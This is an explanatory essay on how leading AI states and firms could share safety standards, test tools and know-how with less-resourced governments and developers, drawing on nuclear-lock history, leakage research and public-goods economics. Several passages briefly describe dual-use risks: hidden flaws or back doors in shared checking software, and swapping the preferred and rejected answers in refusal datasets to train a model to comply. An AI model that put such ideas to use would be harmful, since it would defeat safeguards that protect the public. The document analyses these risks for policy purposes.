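# Sharing AI safety standards and expertise with less-resourced developers and states without coercion

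## What is shared, who would share it, and who lacks it

Sharing AI safety expertise means helping others to test AI systems and keep them from causing harm. The help can range from a published checklist to a team of engineers on loan for a year. Most of this expertise belongs to the leaders, a small group of states and companies with the most advanced AI and the most experience in testing and securing it. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), most of the leading companies have their headquarters in the United States or China. AI products cross borders far more easily than the ability to check them. Less-resourced developers and states are the companies, laboratories and governments that build, adapt or use AI but lack the money, staff, computing power or access to assess its safety themselves.

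Suppose the health ministry of a low-income country wants a chatbot that answers callers' questions about pregnancy, fever and medicines. A foreign vendor offers one built on a larger company's language model and presents good scores on medical exam questions in English. The ministry's callers speak four other languages. Nobody on its staff has tested a language model, it has no set of local questions with known correct answers, and the vendor's demonstration allows a few dozen queries. Published research probably would not show how well the chatbot would work for these callers either, since the World Bank found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

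Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, described much the same position at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. KT Press quoted him as saying that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". He said most states cannot assess a frontier model (one of the most capable at present) and will not be able to for years.

### What the ministry could receive

A safety standard is a written requirement or agreed method for making, testing or running an AI system safely, whether voluntary or binding. With a standard, the ministry would at least know what to demand of the vendor on the matters the standard covers. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias points governments to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's policies and procedures for managing AI risks. A vendor could meet this standard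 and still sell a chatbot that gets a child's dose wrong in a language its engineers never tested.

A template is a ready-made document or tool that others can copy and adapt, such as a model safety policy, an incident report form or a suite of test questions. Much of this is already free. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, software that puts questions to a model in bulk and scores the answers. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the American company Anthropic also offer test tools. Such software would save the ministry a good deal of programming, but someone still has to write the questions. Dias reports that Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, brought together social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities to adapt an existing safety benchmark for Hindi speakers. They produced about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related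 crimes, and people reviewed and translated every one.

What is shared also includes know-how, or tacit knowledge, which documents do not fully convey and people pass on by working together. A tester who has read thousands of chatbot answers learns to spot those that are confident but wrong, and may be unable to write down how. Training and staff time therefore belong on the list alongside the manuals. AI Safety Asia, an organisation that trains policymakers, gave Indonesian officials courses of two and four days. That is long enough to learn what to ask a vendor, but a ministry that wanted to run its own tests would probably need to work with an experienced tester for months.

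The testers also need access to the model. Querying a commercial model can cost thousands of dollars, and testers who run the model themselves need the computers to do it. After the launch, the ministry would want a warning whenever the same chatbot failed somewhere else. According to KT Press, a UN scientific panel has noted that no single company or country is likely to see enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

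All these things serve AI assurance, which means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result, for example by evaluation, audit or certification. A foreign institute could provide assurance by testing the chatbot and sending the ministry a report, without the ministry learning anything about how to do the work. Capacity building uses training, tools, money or institutions to enable the recipient to do the work itself. The foreign report would arrive sooner and might well be better, but the vendor will keep updating the chatbot, and the ministry would have to ask for a new report after each large update.

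### Two kinds of recipient

The ministry mainly uses AI, while a small developer builds or adapts it and has other problems. The World Bank says developing countries can adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions, or advance the technology itself, though it considers the last out of reach for most of them in the near future. Its example of adapting is a software developer in São Paulo making an app that identifies crop diseases from photographs. She uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes code with Anthropic's Claude Code and rents her servers from a cloud provider.

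A developer like her can often change the model, and each change may undo a safeguard. Dias points out that testing a model on its own misses the risks that come from fine-tuning (further training on new data) and from the instructions, filters and interfaces that a developer adds. She therefore needs test suites for the whole product, information from the model's maker about known weaknesses, cheap computing time and, if she works alone, someone to ask for advice. She may also need an incentive to do this work. One practitioner told Dias that the companies in developing countries that carry out assurance mostly have international clients, and do it because of rules in richer countries, such as the EU's AI Act.

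The ministry needs a contract requiring the vendor to share test results, a set of local questions, someone independent to interpret the answers, and people to call when something goes wrong. It does not need to alter the model. The World Bank advises governments to use their buying power to test and evaluate AI products before they expand their use. A ministry can follow that advice only if someone acting on its behalf understands the tests, so helping only developers would leave it relying on the vendor's word.

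### Safety help, benefits and capability

Sharing safety knowledge is meant to help the ministry determine whether the advice its callers get is safe. A free subscription to the chatbot would share AI's benefits with the ministry, and lessons in training a stronger medical model would transfer capability, but neither would show whether that advice is safe.

In practice the three overlap. Processors that a donor gives for testing can also train models, and a tester with access to a model can put it to ordinary use. Donors can also have mixed purposes. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the US standards agency NIST's reasons for wanting more money for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the American government. They include cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and the "global adoption of American AI". *AI safety and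 security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that technology transfer benefits poorer countries only when it takes account of local conditions, including the safety requirements that fit them. That is a good reason to send safety knowledge along with a product, but not to count the product itself as safety help.

### How large the gap is

Dias compares the money that India and Brazil first allotted to AI trust and safety with the budgets of four richer governments' AI safety institutes. By these figures, the United States spends about forty times as much as India. But two surveys of the institutes show that the sums are of different kinds: *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, and *The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the Centre for Future Generations. Newer figures for two of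 the institutes come from Britain's science ministry, DSIT, and from FedScoop's July 2026 news report *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

| Government | Sum in the comparison | What the sum is | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $82 million | A request in a budget submission to Congress | $10 million received in fiscal 2026, per FedScoop |
| United Kingdom | $65 million | A yearly budget of about £50 million, per CSIS | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, per DSIT |
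| European Union | $51 million | Apparently set-up funding of €46.5 million, which the Centre for Future Generations lists | – |
| Canada | $36.5 million | Apparently a pledge of C$50 million over an unspecified period, per CSIS | – |
| Brazil | $7 million | An initial allocation | – |
| India | $2 million | An initial allocation | – |

CAISI received the same $10 million in each of the two years before 2026, not far above Brazil's $7 million. These budgets are a poor measure of how well each country can test frontier models, partly because they leave out companies, where much of the expertise is. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that the specialists CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The budgets also leave out neighbouring offices. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts all of NIST's AI research and measurement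 work at $55 million, including CAISI's share. Budgets also depend on politics. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, although the leading laboratories are mostly American.

The two lowest figures, for India and Brazil, are hard to verify because the CSIS survey that Dias cites covers the members of an international network of institutes to which neither country belonged. Neither is a low-income country, and the comparison includes no figure for a government like the ministry's.

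The institutes have few people to lend, so a large programme of working side by side would also need staff from the companies. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each in 2024, according to CSIS. NIST has asked for $28 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, and the congressman sponsoring a bill to write the centre into law thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year.

The usual reference for the cost of testing is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which researchers at Stanford University first published in 2022. They used more than 17 million queries to score 30 models on seven measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity, across 42 scenarios. According to Dias's summary, they paid $38,001 for access to the commercial models, and the open models used about 19,500 hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That is more than two years of continuous use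 of one GPU. At the lowest cloud price Dias quotes, about $500 a month, renting one for that long would cost about $13,000, though a GPU that cheap would take longer to do the same work.

The ministry has only one chatbot to test, so its access fees should be a small fraction of this four-year-old HELM figure. But the figure understates the ministry's other costs, because HELM used English questions, most of which already existed, and neither of the two figures includes anyone's pay. Before their first experiment, researchers who adapted a well-known bias test to India had to check the question templates by hand, employ annotators to judge their relevance, translate them into seven languages and have people verify the translations. The ministry would also need clinicians. It would probably spend more on people than on machines, so a donor who covered only the access fees would leave the larger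 expense unfunded.

Computing power is far more concentrated than the public budgets. According to data that Dias cites from the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU clusters in June 2025 and China had 15 percent. Only 33 countries had data centres able to train or run AI models. The shares are a year and a half old, but recent spending gives little reason to expect a more even spread. The World Bank projects that five American companies will invest more than $750 billion in 2026, more than the yearly output of Argentina.

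Testing takes much less computing power than training, though. Dias puts the minimum for evaluating a medium or large model at four to eight GPUs with ample memory, and a ministry that queries a commercial model over the internet needs no GPUs of its own. The shortage has more effect on developers who run open models themselves and on testers whose countries restrict the movement of personal data. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to use two costly techniques, federated learning (which trains a model on data that stay on local devices) and blockchain cryptography, to assess AI safety within the region's data laws. Simple anonymisation would have given similar protection for a fraction of the cost.

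Citing the World Development Report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters in November 2026 that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). This fits an earlier estimate by World Bank experts, in Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security, resilience*, that only 20 percent of low-income countries have a fully functional team. With about 25 low-income countries, that would be five.

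The raw ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the high-income group has more than three times as many countries. High-income countries average roughly six teams each, and low-income countries a quarter of one. These are very probably computer security teams, which deal with break-ins and malicious software and would not ordinarily handle a chatbot's bad advice about fever. Even so, most low-income governments have no such team to receive incident warnings, however freely the leaders share them, and this limits one of the cheapest kinds of help.

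The ministry lacks testers, local test questions and a response team more than it lacks software, and some institute or company abroad could supply part of what is missing. Does that institute or company owe the ministry help, or would helping at least be prudent? The ministry would also be in a poor position to bargain, since a government that cannot test a chatbot cannot easily judge the advice of those who offer to test it. What terms would leave the ministry free to refuse an offer, or to accept it and change it?

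## Which kinds of safety knowledge can be transferred, and what else leaks with them

An institute could email a foreign ministry an incident form, and the ministry's staff could fill it in the next day. Passing on a skilled tester's sense of which answers to distrust would take months of joint work on real cases. That work is also a risk for the institute, because engineers who work together that long learn things about each other's systems that nobody planned to share.

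In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines both problems in the case of nuclear weapons. He asks why the United States gave some nuclear-armed states the technology to prevent accidental or unauthorised explosions but withheld it from others. An accident with any country's weapon could start a war, so the most experienced state has a reason to help everyone, including its enemies.

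### Locks on nuclear weapons

Earlier explanations concentrated on the political costs and proliferation risks to the donor. Ding adds the complexity of the technology. An engineer can explain the principle of a simple device with few parts in a paragraph, but a complex device has many interdependent parts, and some of the skill of making them work together is tacit. A complex device may also be so closely integrated with the weapon that nobody can explain it without explaining part of the weapon.

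Engineers transferring complex technology therefore have to discuss it at length without revealing design secrets. The donor's engineers must trust the recipient's not to probe for those secrets, and the recipient's must trust that the device does only what the donor says it does. Ding argues that this trust comes from technical cooperation. Without it, he expects complex transfers to fail even when both governments would gain from them. He tests the argument on four cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

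The oldest case is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. Between 1961 and 1963 it shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union, although the two countries came close to war over Berlin and Cuba in the same years. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the episode as a precedent for AI. In their account, both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. A Soviet engineer who knew roughly what the lock did could design one alone, so neither side had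 to trust the other much.

By the 1990s the locks were far more complex, sat deep inside the warhead, and could disable it if tampered with. The United States withheld this technology from China between 1990 and 1999, though China was probably interested in American expertise. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, and eager to learn. Hecker once directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and was one of Ding's interviewees. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but these collapsed within a few years amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

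Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might seize one. In Ding's case study, which runs to 2003, the United States still withheld its complex weapon locks because officials feared revealing too much about warhead design. Pakistani officials worried that the locks might contain a hidden back door that would let the United States disable Pakistan's weapons. The two countries' weapons scientists had little history of working together, so a Pakistani engineer had little reason to believe an American who said there was no back door.

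The United States shared complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007. American and Soviet scientists had already worked together on methods of verifying nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, towards the end of the Cold War, and the directors of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits soon after the Soviet Union fell. A 1994 agreement allowed the two countries to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Years of joint projects let engineers show each other how systems worked in practice and learn which questions the other side could not answer. According to Ding, this is how they passed on tacit knowledge without giving away sensitive designs.

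Four cases with one donor are weak evidence for a general theory. The United States made every decision under its own secrecy laws, so we can infer little about how another donor would behave. Only one case involved simple technology, and it came about thirty years before the others. The recipients also differed in ways other than trust. Russia already had an arsenal comparable to the American one, so its engineers had fewer design secrets to learn than Chinese or Pakistani engineers did. Washington was also unusually afraid of theft from Russian stockpiles after the Soviet collapse. The three decisions on complex technology could be predicted from how much each recipient could learn about warheads, without considering trust.

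The archives and interviews help to separate these explanations because they record the reasons officials and scientists gave. But scientists who spent years on exchanges with Russia are likely to think that exchanges matter. Politics can also disrupt technical cooperation. According to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Trust among engineers probably makes a complex transfer possible, but governments can still stop it.

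The Soviet case also depended on the recipient's skill. A bare idea was enough for the Soviet Union because it had many weapons engineers who could work out the rest. The health ministry has no comparable experts. A document that would be enough for a rival superpower may be useless to a small state unless someone spends a few weeks there helping to apply it.

### From locks to AI

An incident form is the closest AI equivalent of the early lock. It records what happened, which system was involved, who was harmed and how badly. Bucknall and colleagues point out that countries would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which incidents are serious enough to report, and who should receive the details. All of this can be written down, and a few worked examples would show the ministry's staff whether to report a wrong answer about fever.

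Completed incident reports are harder to share than the blank form. Existing public databases draw on news articles, but incidents that never reach the news may be just as important. A report of such an incident may contain a patient's medical details or describe a weakness that the vendor has not yet fixed. Before the ministry sends any reports, it will want to know who will read them.

The software in a test suite can be shared more freely than the questions. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are both open source, and the international network of AI safety institutes used them in a pilot testing exercise. Publishing the questions can make them less useful, because if they end up in a model's training data, the model may score well only because it has seen the answers. Bucknall and colleagues list this problem among the main doubts about current evaluations. An institute that wants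 its questions to stay useful has to keep some of them private and share those only with testers it trusts.

Much of the skill is in using the suite. An experienced tester knows how to rephrase a question until the model shows its full ability, and can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from a badly worded prompt. The ministry's staff could learn some of this by testing the actual chatbot alongside the institute's staff, in the four languages its callers speak.

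One common way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Anyone can read how the algorithm works, but papers are less help in deciding which answers people should prefer. A parent whose child has swallowed too many tablets needs to know what dose is dangerous, and someone planning to poison a child might ask the same question. Developers learn which requests the model should refuse by testing a version, finding that it refuses too much or too little, and changing the training examples.

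A recipe's effect also depends on the rest of the system. The developer in São Paulo who builds on a DeepSeek model cannot assume that a recipe another company developed for its own model will have the same effect on hers. Her further training on crop diseases also changes the model. She would benefit most from talking to someone who trained the DeepSeek model, but some companies keep part of their safety research private.

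Protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, is the item most like a modern warhead lock. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. General rules are easy to write down, such as limiting who can access the weights, recording every access and keeping encryption keys in special hardware. But a company that explained in detail how it applied these rules would show thieves how its defences work.

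Bucknall and colleagues accept that individual companies' security measures must remain confidential, but suggest that countries could agree on technical standards for protecting weights and on ways for an outsider to check a company's security without seeing the weights. They cite international cryptography standards as a precedent, since countries worked on those together while each maintained its own secure implementation. This kind of cooperation would be enough for most less-resourced developers and states. The ministry, for example, holds no weights, and the São Paulo developer's model is already mostly public. A national laboratory that trained its own strong model would need much closer help and would find it harder to get.

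Like Pakistan, a government that installs foreign AI test software in its health system may fear that the software does something else as well. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar danger between rivals, in which one side hides a flaw in a jointly built checking tool and later uses it to fake compliance. They propose developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Open development has an advantage over a sealed lock, whose user has to take the maker's word. Even if a health ministry could not read the code itself, it could rely on the many other users who can, or hire one of them.

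### What a rival might learn

Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of working together in four areas of technical AI safety that others have proposed for cooperation, and they judge two of the areas less difficult than the other two. One risk is capability leakage, in which sharing safety methods also transfers knowledge that makes the recipient's AI more powerful. Joint work may advance the most capable AI everywhere, or it may help a rival catch up. Cooperation may also expose secrets outside AI, such as how a country's power grid could fail, or give a partner access that it can use for sabotage.

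One of the easier areas to share is verification, which means confirming a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. Checking such a claim reveals little new information. One comparison is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. Verification can still leak information, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count processors will also see the locks on the doors, and joint work on verification devices may require each side to disclose how its hardware works.

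Protocols are the other area where knowledge is easier to share. They are written procedures and good practices, including the incident standards and company safety policies that less-resourced developers could copy. Writing them down mostly organises what all the parties already know, and gives nobody access to anyone's systems. The main danger the authors see is that states and companies will shape the standards to serve their own interests.

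Shared infrastructure is harder because it has many uses. A computing cluster that a group of countries builds for safety research could also be used to train a harmful model, and a partner could tamper with the cluster. But partners who share a cluster are more likely to notice how the others use it. The paper makes an exception for general evaluation software such as Inspect, on the grounds that it exposes little.

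Evaluations are harder to share safely, mainly because the techniques testers use to find the limits of a model's ability can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers still use the instruction, and developers have built it into some products. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer who wants to create that ability. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may require knowledge that governments keep secret, and joint testing may give the partner privileged access to the model.

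These judgements are based on reasoning and examples rather than measurements, and they concern rivals such as the United States and China. Most less-resourced states are not rivals of the donor and are unlikely to overtake it, although they could pass on what they learn to someone who might.

A donor who judged by area alone would also make a mistake with the ministry, which most needs help with evaluations. Testing whether a chatbot gives false advice about fever in four local languages reveals almost nothing about weapons or hacking. The authors themselves say that rivals can avoid exposing secrets by evaluating topics such as false or biased content, and that cooperation is especially useful for testing models in many languages. A donor should therefore pay more attention to what a test covers than to the fact that it is an evaluation.

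RLHF is a harder case because the leak comes with the safety method itself. Bucknall and colleagues give it as an example of a safety technique that also improves a model's performance. People comparing answers usually prefer the more helpful one, so a developer who learns to train for safe answers also learns to train for useful ones. The training examples can also be misused. A dataset that pairs dangerous requests with refusals shows what the developer wanted to prevent, and someone could swap the preferred and rejected answers to train a model to comply. Both problems can arise without risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a system has become safer.

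### Evidence from civil nuclear help

Civil nuclear assistance has a long record of leakage, or at least of attempts to measure it. Since the 1950s, governments have supplied reactors, materials and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire the bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists raised the likelihood. His 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, extended the argument and separated different kinds of agreement. Agreements on nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of pursuing weapons.

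In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the International Atomic Energy Agency's Technical Cooperation programme, which they call the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. States that received its aid on the fuel cycle, the steps by which uranium becomes reactor fuel and then waste, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The finding is awkward for the agency, which also inspects nuclear facilities to make sure that states do not divert material to weapons.

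Neither finding proves that the help caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wanted a bomb, or thought it might want one later, had good reason to ask for civil help first. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tried to guard against this problem by using data from 1954 to 2000 to measure whether a country had a reactor in one year and whether it started a weapons programme in the next. The result depends on what counts as a nuclear energy programme.

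| Definition of a nuclear energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with one | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of observations gives only about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole data set. About four began in countries with a reactor in operation or under construction, and one of those countries had a working reactor. With so few cases, a single country can change the result. Miller ran nine main statistical models, and the effect of an energy programme was not statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level in any of them. With the broader definition and controls for wealth and industry, an energy programme was associated with 40 percent higher odds of pursuing weapons. A strong industrial base was associated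 with about seven times the odds.

Miller argues that politics makes it harder for a country to use the skills it gains from a nuclear energy programme to build weapons, though he does not deny that it gains them. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a secret weapons programme becomes easier to detect, and a country that imports its fuel has more to lose from sanctions. He also counted reactors, while Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Miller did not set out to test know-how in general, because every weapons programme needs some of it and a link would be almost true by definition. His results therefore do little to challenge Fuhrmann's finding about training scientists.

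Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil cooperation may often have held back weapons programmes in developing countries. His case is Yugoslavia under Tito, where foreign contacts gave nuclear scientists other career options, including jobs abroad. The case suggests that people who receive training may leave, but one country is not enough to establish how often this happens.

Two broader reviews also found gaps in the evidence. Sagan (2011), in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, concluded that robust knowledge about the link between civilian nuclear power and weapons was still lacking. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, found that few of the variables used in statistical studies explained the spread of weapons well, and even fewer improved predictions. On this evidence, civil nuclear help probably made some weapons programmes easier, but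 nobody can say with confidence how many countries it led to start one.

The agreements Fuhrmann studied covered technology, materials and know-how for peaceful use, under a treaty bargain that promised such help to states without nuclear weapons. This broad help resembles a gift of processors or a course in training AI models more than a set of questions about fever. A donor worried about leakage has most reason to scrutinize broad gifts like these, and little reason to withhold a form or a local test suite.

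| Type of knowledge | How it travels | What may leak |
|---|---|---|
| Incident form and definitions | On paper, with worked examples | Almost nothing from the blank form; completed reports may expose patients or unfixed weaknesses |
| General test software | As open code, with some training | Little, though developers can also use it to improve their models |
| Test questions and testing skill | Questions on paper, some of them privately; skill through joint testing | The questions themselves, into training data; prompts that raise performance; secrets, if the subject is weapons or hacking |
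| Training a model to refuse | The algorithm on paper; judgement through work on the same model | Methods that make models more useful in general; examples that someone could reverse |
| Securing model weights | General rules on paper; details only between parties that trust each other | The donor's own defences and their weak points |

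## Why leading states and firms might help out of self-interest

A leading state or firm that cared only about its own citizens or shareholders might still pay for safeguards in another country, since an AI accident or misuse there can do damage at home. Sometimes it cannot prevent that damage alone, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. Helping that participant may cost less than the damage would. The argument also assumes, less obviously, that safer methods reduce total harm. Each of these premises holds for only some AI risks.

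Harm from AI can cross borders. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) mentions cyberattacks and help with making chemical or biological weapons. It also gives an example from outside AI, in which the United States, out of prudence, shares its surveillance data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. A collision between two foreign satellites would scatter debris that could hit American ones, so the United States benefits even when it distrusts the government it warns.

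Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is a global example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues examine how far the idea fits AI. Public goods are usually underfunded because of free riding, in which each beneficiary hopes that others will pay. The exception is when there is a privileged group, an actor or set of actors that gains enough to provide the good whatever anyone else does. The self-interested case for helping is that leading states and firms are sometimes in this position. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that the label may present AI safety as everyone's concern and so blur the responsibility of the few states and companies that build the most powerful systems.

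### How contributions add up

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good depends on how individual contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed summation, in which only the total counts. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Suppose three states put 1, 4 and 5 units of effort into safety, and a donor helps the poorest raise its 1 to 2. The level of safety rises from 10 to 11 under summation, doubles from 1 to 2 under the weakest-link rule, and stays at 5 under the best-shot rule.

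| Rule | Safety at first | Safety after the help | An AI problem that roughly fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 10 | 11 | Reducing everyday fraud committed with AI tools |
| Weakest link | 1 | 2 | Keeping thieves from a dangerous model that several companies store |
| Best shot | 5 | 5 | Discovering a reliable way to prove that a system is safe |

The same unit of help that doubles everyone's safety under the weakest-link rule achieves nothing under the best-shot rule. Thieves who want a model's weights will try the company with the weakest security, so a leader that stores copies in a partner's data centre has good reason to pay for the partner's security. With a best-shot problem, a leader would do better to spend the money on its own researchers, although poorer states without engineers might still be unable to use what those researchers discover.

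Blomquist and colleagues apply weakest-link reasoning to basic safety and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, and compare it to disease surveillance. That seems too broad. The health ministry with the chatbot trains no models and stores no weights, so it could hardly be the weak link in an accident with a frontier model. Such an accident would most likely begin in one of the leaders' laboratories, and Blomquist and colleagues accept that most risks may originate in a handful of countries. Weakest-link reasoning better fits a state that hosts powerful models, or one where criminals can work undisturbed.

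Free riding should be mildest where the weakest-link rule applies, because a state that neglects its part lowers its own safety and no other state's effort can make up for it. Hirshleifer concluded that this rule reduces the shortage of public goods, while the best-shot rule worsens it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports that laboratory experiments strongly confirmed these predictions. However, a state may be unable to do its part even if it wants to.

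Smallpox could return to any country as long as it survived in another. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, explains that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so success depended on help from others. The money was hard to raise and the campaign very nearly failed, even though the benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the costs, which in theory should have prevented free riding from threatening that help. According to *Smallpox and Global Governance*, an article on the *Global Policy* journal's website, international donors gave $98 million, and the countries where smallpox was still endemic spent $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, now recovers its contribution every 26 days in savings on vaccination and health care.

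Donors would find it harder to decide whether to fund AI safeguards than smallpox eradication. Smallpox was a single disease with a working vaccine, and the spending could stop once the disease was gone. AI systems change every few months, so the spending would have no end date, and nobody can calculate the benefits nearly as confidently. If rich states hesitated over smallpox, a favourable estimate for AI safeguards will probably not be enough to persuade them to pay.

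### Paying another state's bill

Suppose a poorer state connects an AI agent to its payment system, which exchanges money with a leading state's banks. Each year there is a 4 percent chance of a failure that spreads to both countries and would cost the leading state $1 billion and the poorer state $200 million. Safeguards costing $20 million a year would reduce the chance to 1 percent.

The poorer state's expected saving is 3 percent of $200 million, or $6 million. It would not spend $20 million to save $6 million, even if it had the money. The leader's expected saving is 3 percent of $1 billion, or $30 million. It can pay the full $20 million and still come out $10 million ahead.

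If the leader's loss were $500 million instead of $1 billion, its expected saving would fall to $15 million, less than the $20 million the safeguards cost. The two countries together would still gain from buying them, because their joint saving would be $21 million. If the poorer state paid $5.5 million and the leader $14.5 million, each would be $500,000 better off. If the poorer state could not find $5.5 million, it could not make this deal, and a purely self-interested leader would then leave the agent unprotected.

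A leader may also have less reason to help when there are more weak links. If the danger came from criminals who could attack through either of two unprotected countries, protecting one would only send them to the other. The leader would have to spend $40 million protecting both to save $30 million. Having more than one potential donor can also delay help. If two rich states each stood to lose $1 billion, either would gain by paying the $20 million alone, but each would gain more if the other paid, so both might wait.

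### When safer systems lead to more accidents

The calculation so far assumes that the poorer state runs one agent both before and after the help. But the state may respond to the greater safety by taking more risks, which is known as risk compensation. If it runs ten deployments, each with a 4 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 34 percent. If the help lowers the risk per deployment to 1 percent, that chance falls to just under 10 percent. If the state then expands to 40 deployments, the chance rises back to 33 percent, and at 41 it is slightly higher than before the help.

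So the improvement disappears once deployments rise about fourfold. The country may still think the expansion worthwhile, since it now has four times as many useful systems for the same risk. The leader paid only to reduce the danger to itself, so it stops coming out ahead after a smaller expansion. In the payment example, a second agent would raise the yearly chance of a failure to about 2 percent. The leader's saving would fall from $30 million to $20 million, just enough to cover the cost of the safeguards.

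*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a more deliberate kind of risk compensation, between states that race to master a military or political technology. In its model, two states learn more about the technology over time. Each can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. That version is the most likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. The paper assumes that both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster. How much worse losing is than winning depends on what the paper calls enmity.

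Some invented numbers show how safety research can backfire in such a race. Suppose each state loses 100 points in a shared disaster. A state beaten in the race loses 30 points if the rivals are moderately hostile and 60 if they are bitter enemies. A state's older system has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster, and its newest system would raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. For a moderately hostile state, that advantage is worth 9 points (30 percent of 30), so it will use the newest system if the disaster risk is below 12 percent, which is 9 percentage points above the older system's risk. For a bitter enemy, the advantage is worth 18 points and the limit is 21 percent.

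| Disaster risk of the newest system | What moderately hostile states use, and the risk they run | What bitter enemies use, and the risk they run |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | The older system, 3% | The newest, 15% |
| 10% | The newest, 10% | The newest, 10% |
| 2% | The newest, 2% | The newest, 2% |

For the moderately hostile states, cutting the newest system's risk from 15 to 10 percent more than triples the danger, because they now dare to use it. Only a much larger improvement makes them safer than they were at the start. The bitter enemies were using the newest system anyway, so every improvement helps. Safety help therefore works most reliably between bitter enemies, though they are the least likely to offer it. Stafford and colleagues conclude more generally that when rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, work to make those technologies safer achieves less than expected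 or increases the total risk. A donor could avoid increasing the risk by waiting until it can offer a large improvement, or by making the older system safer, which gives the recipient another reason to keep using it.

The effect of helping also depends on how far behind and how hostile the recipient is. In the model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Help that inadvertently transfers capability could therefore bring a previously harmless state into the race. A very hostile state that is close behind will cut corners on safety for a chance of winning, but becomes less dangerous if it catches up.

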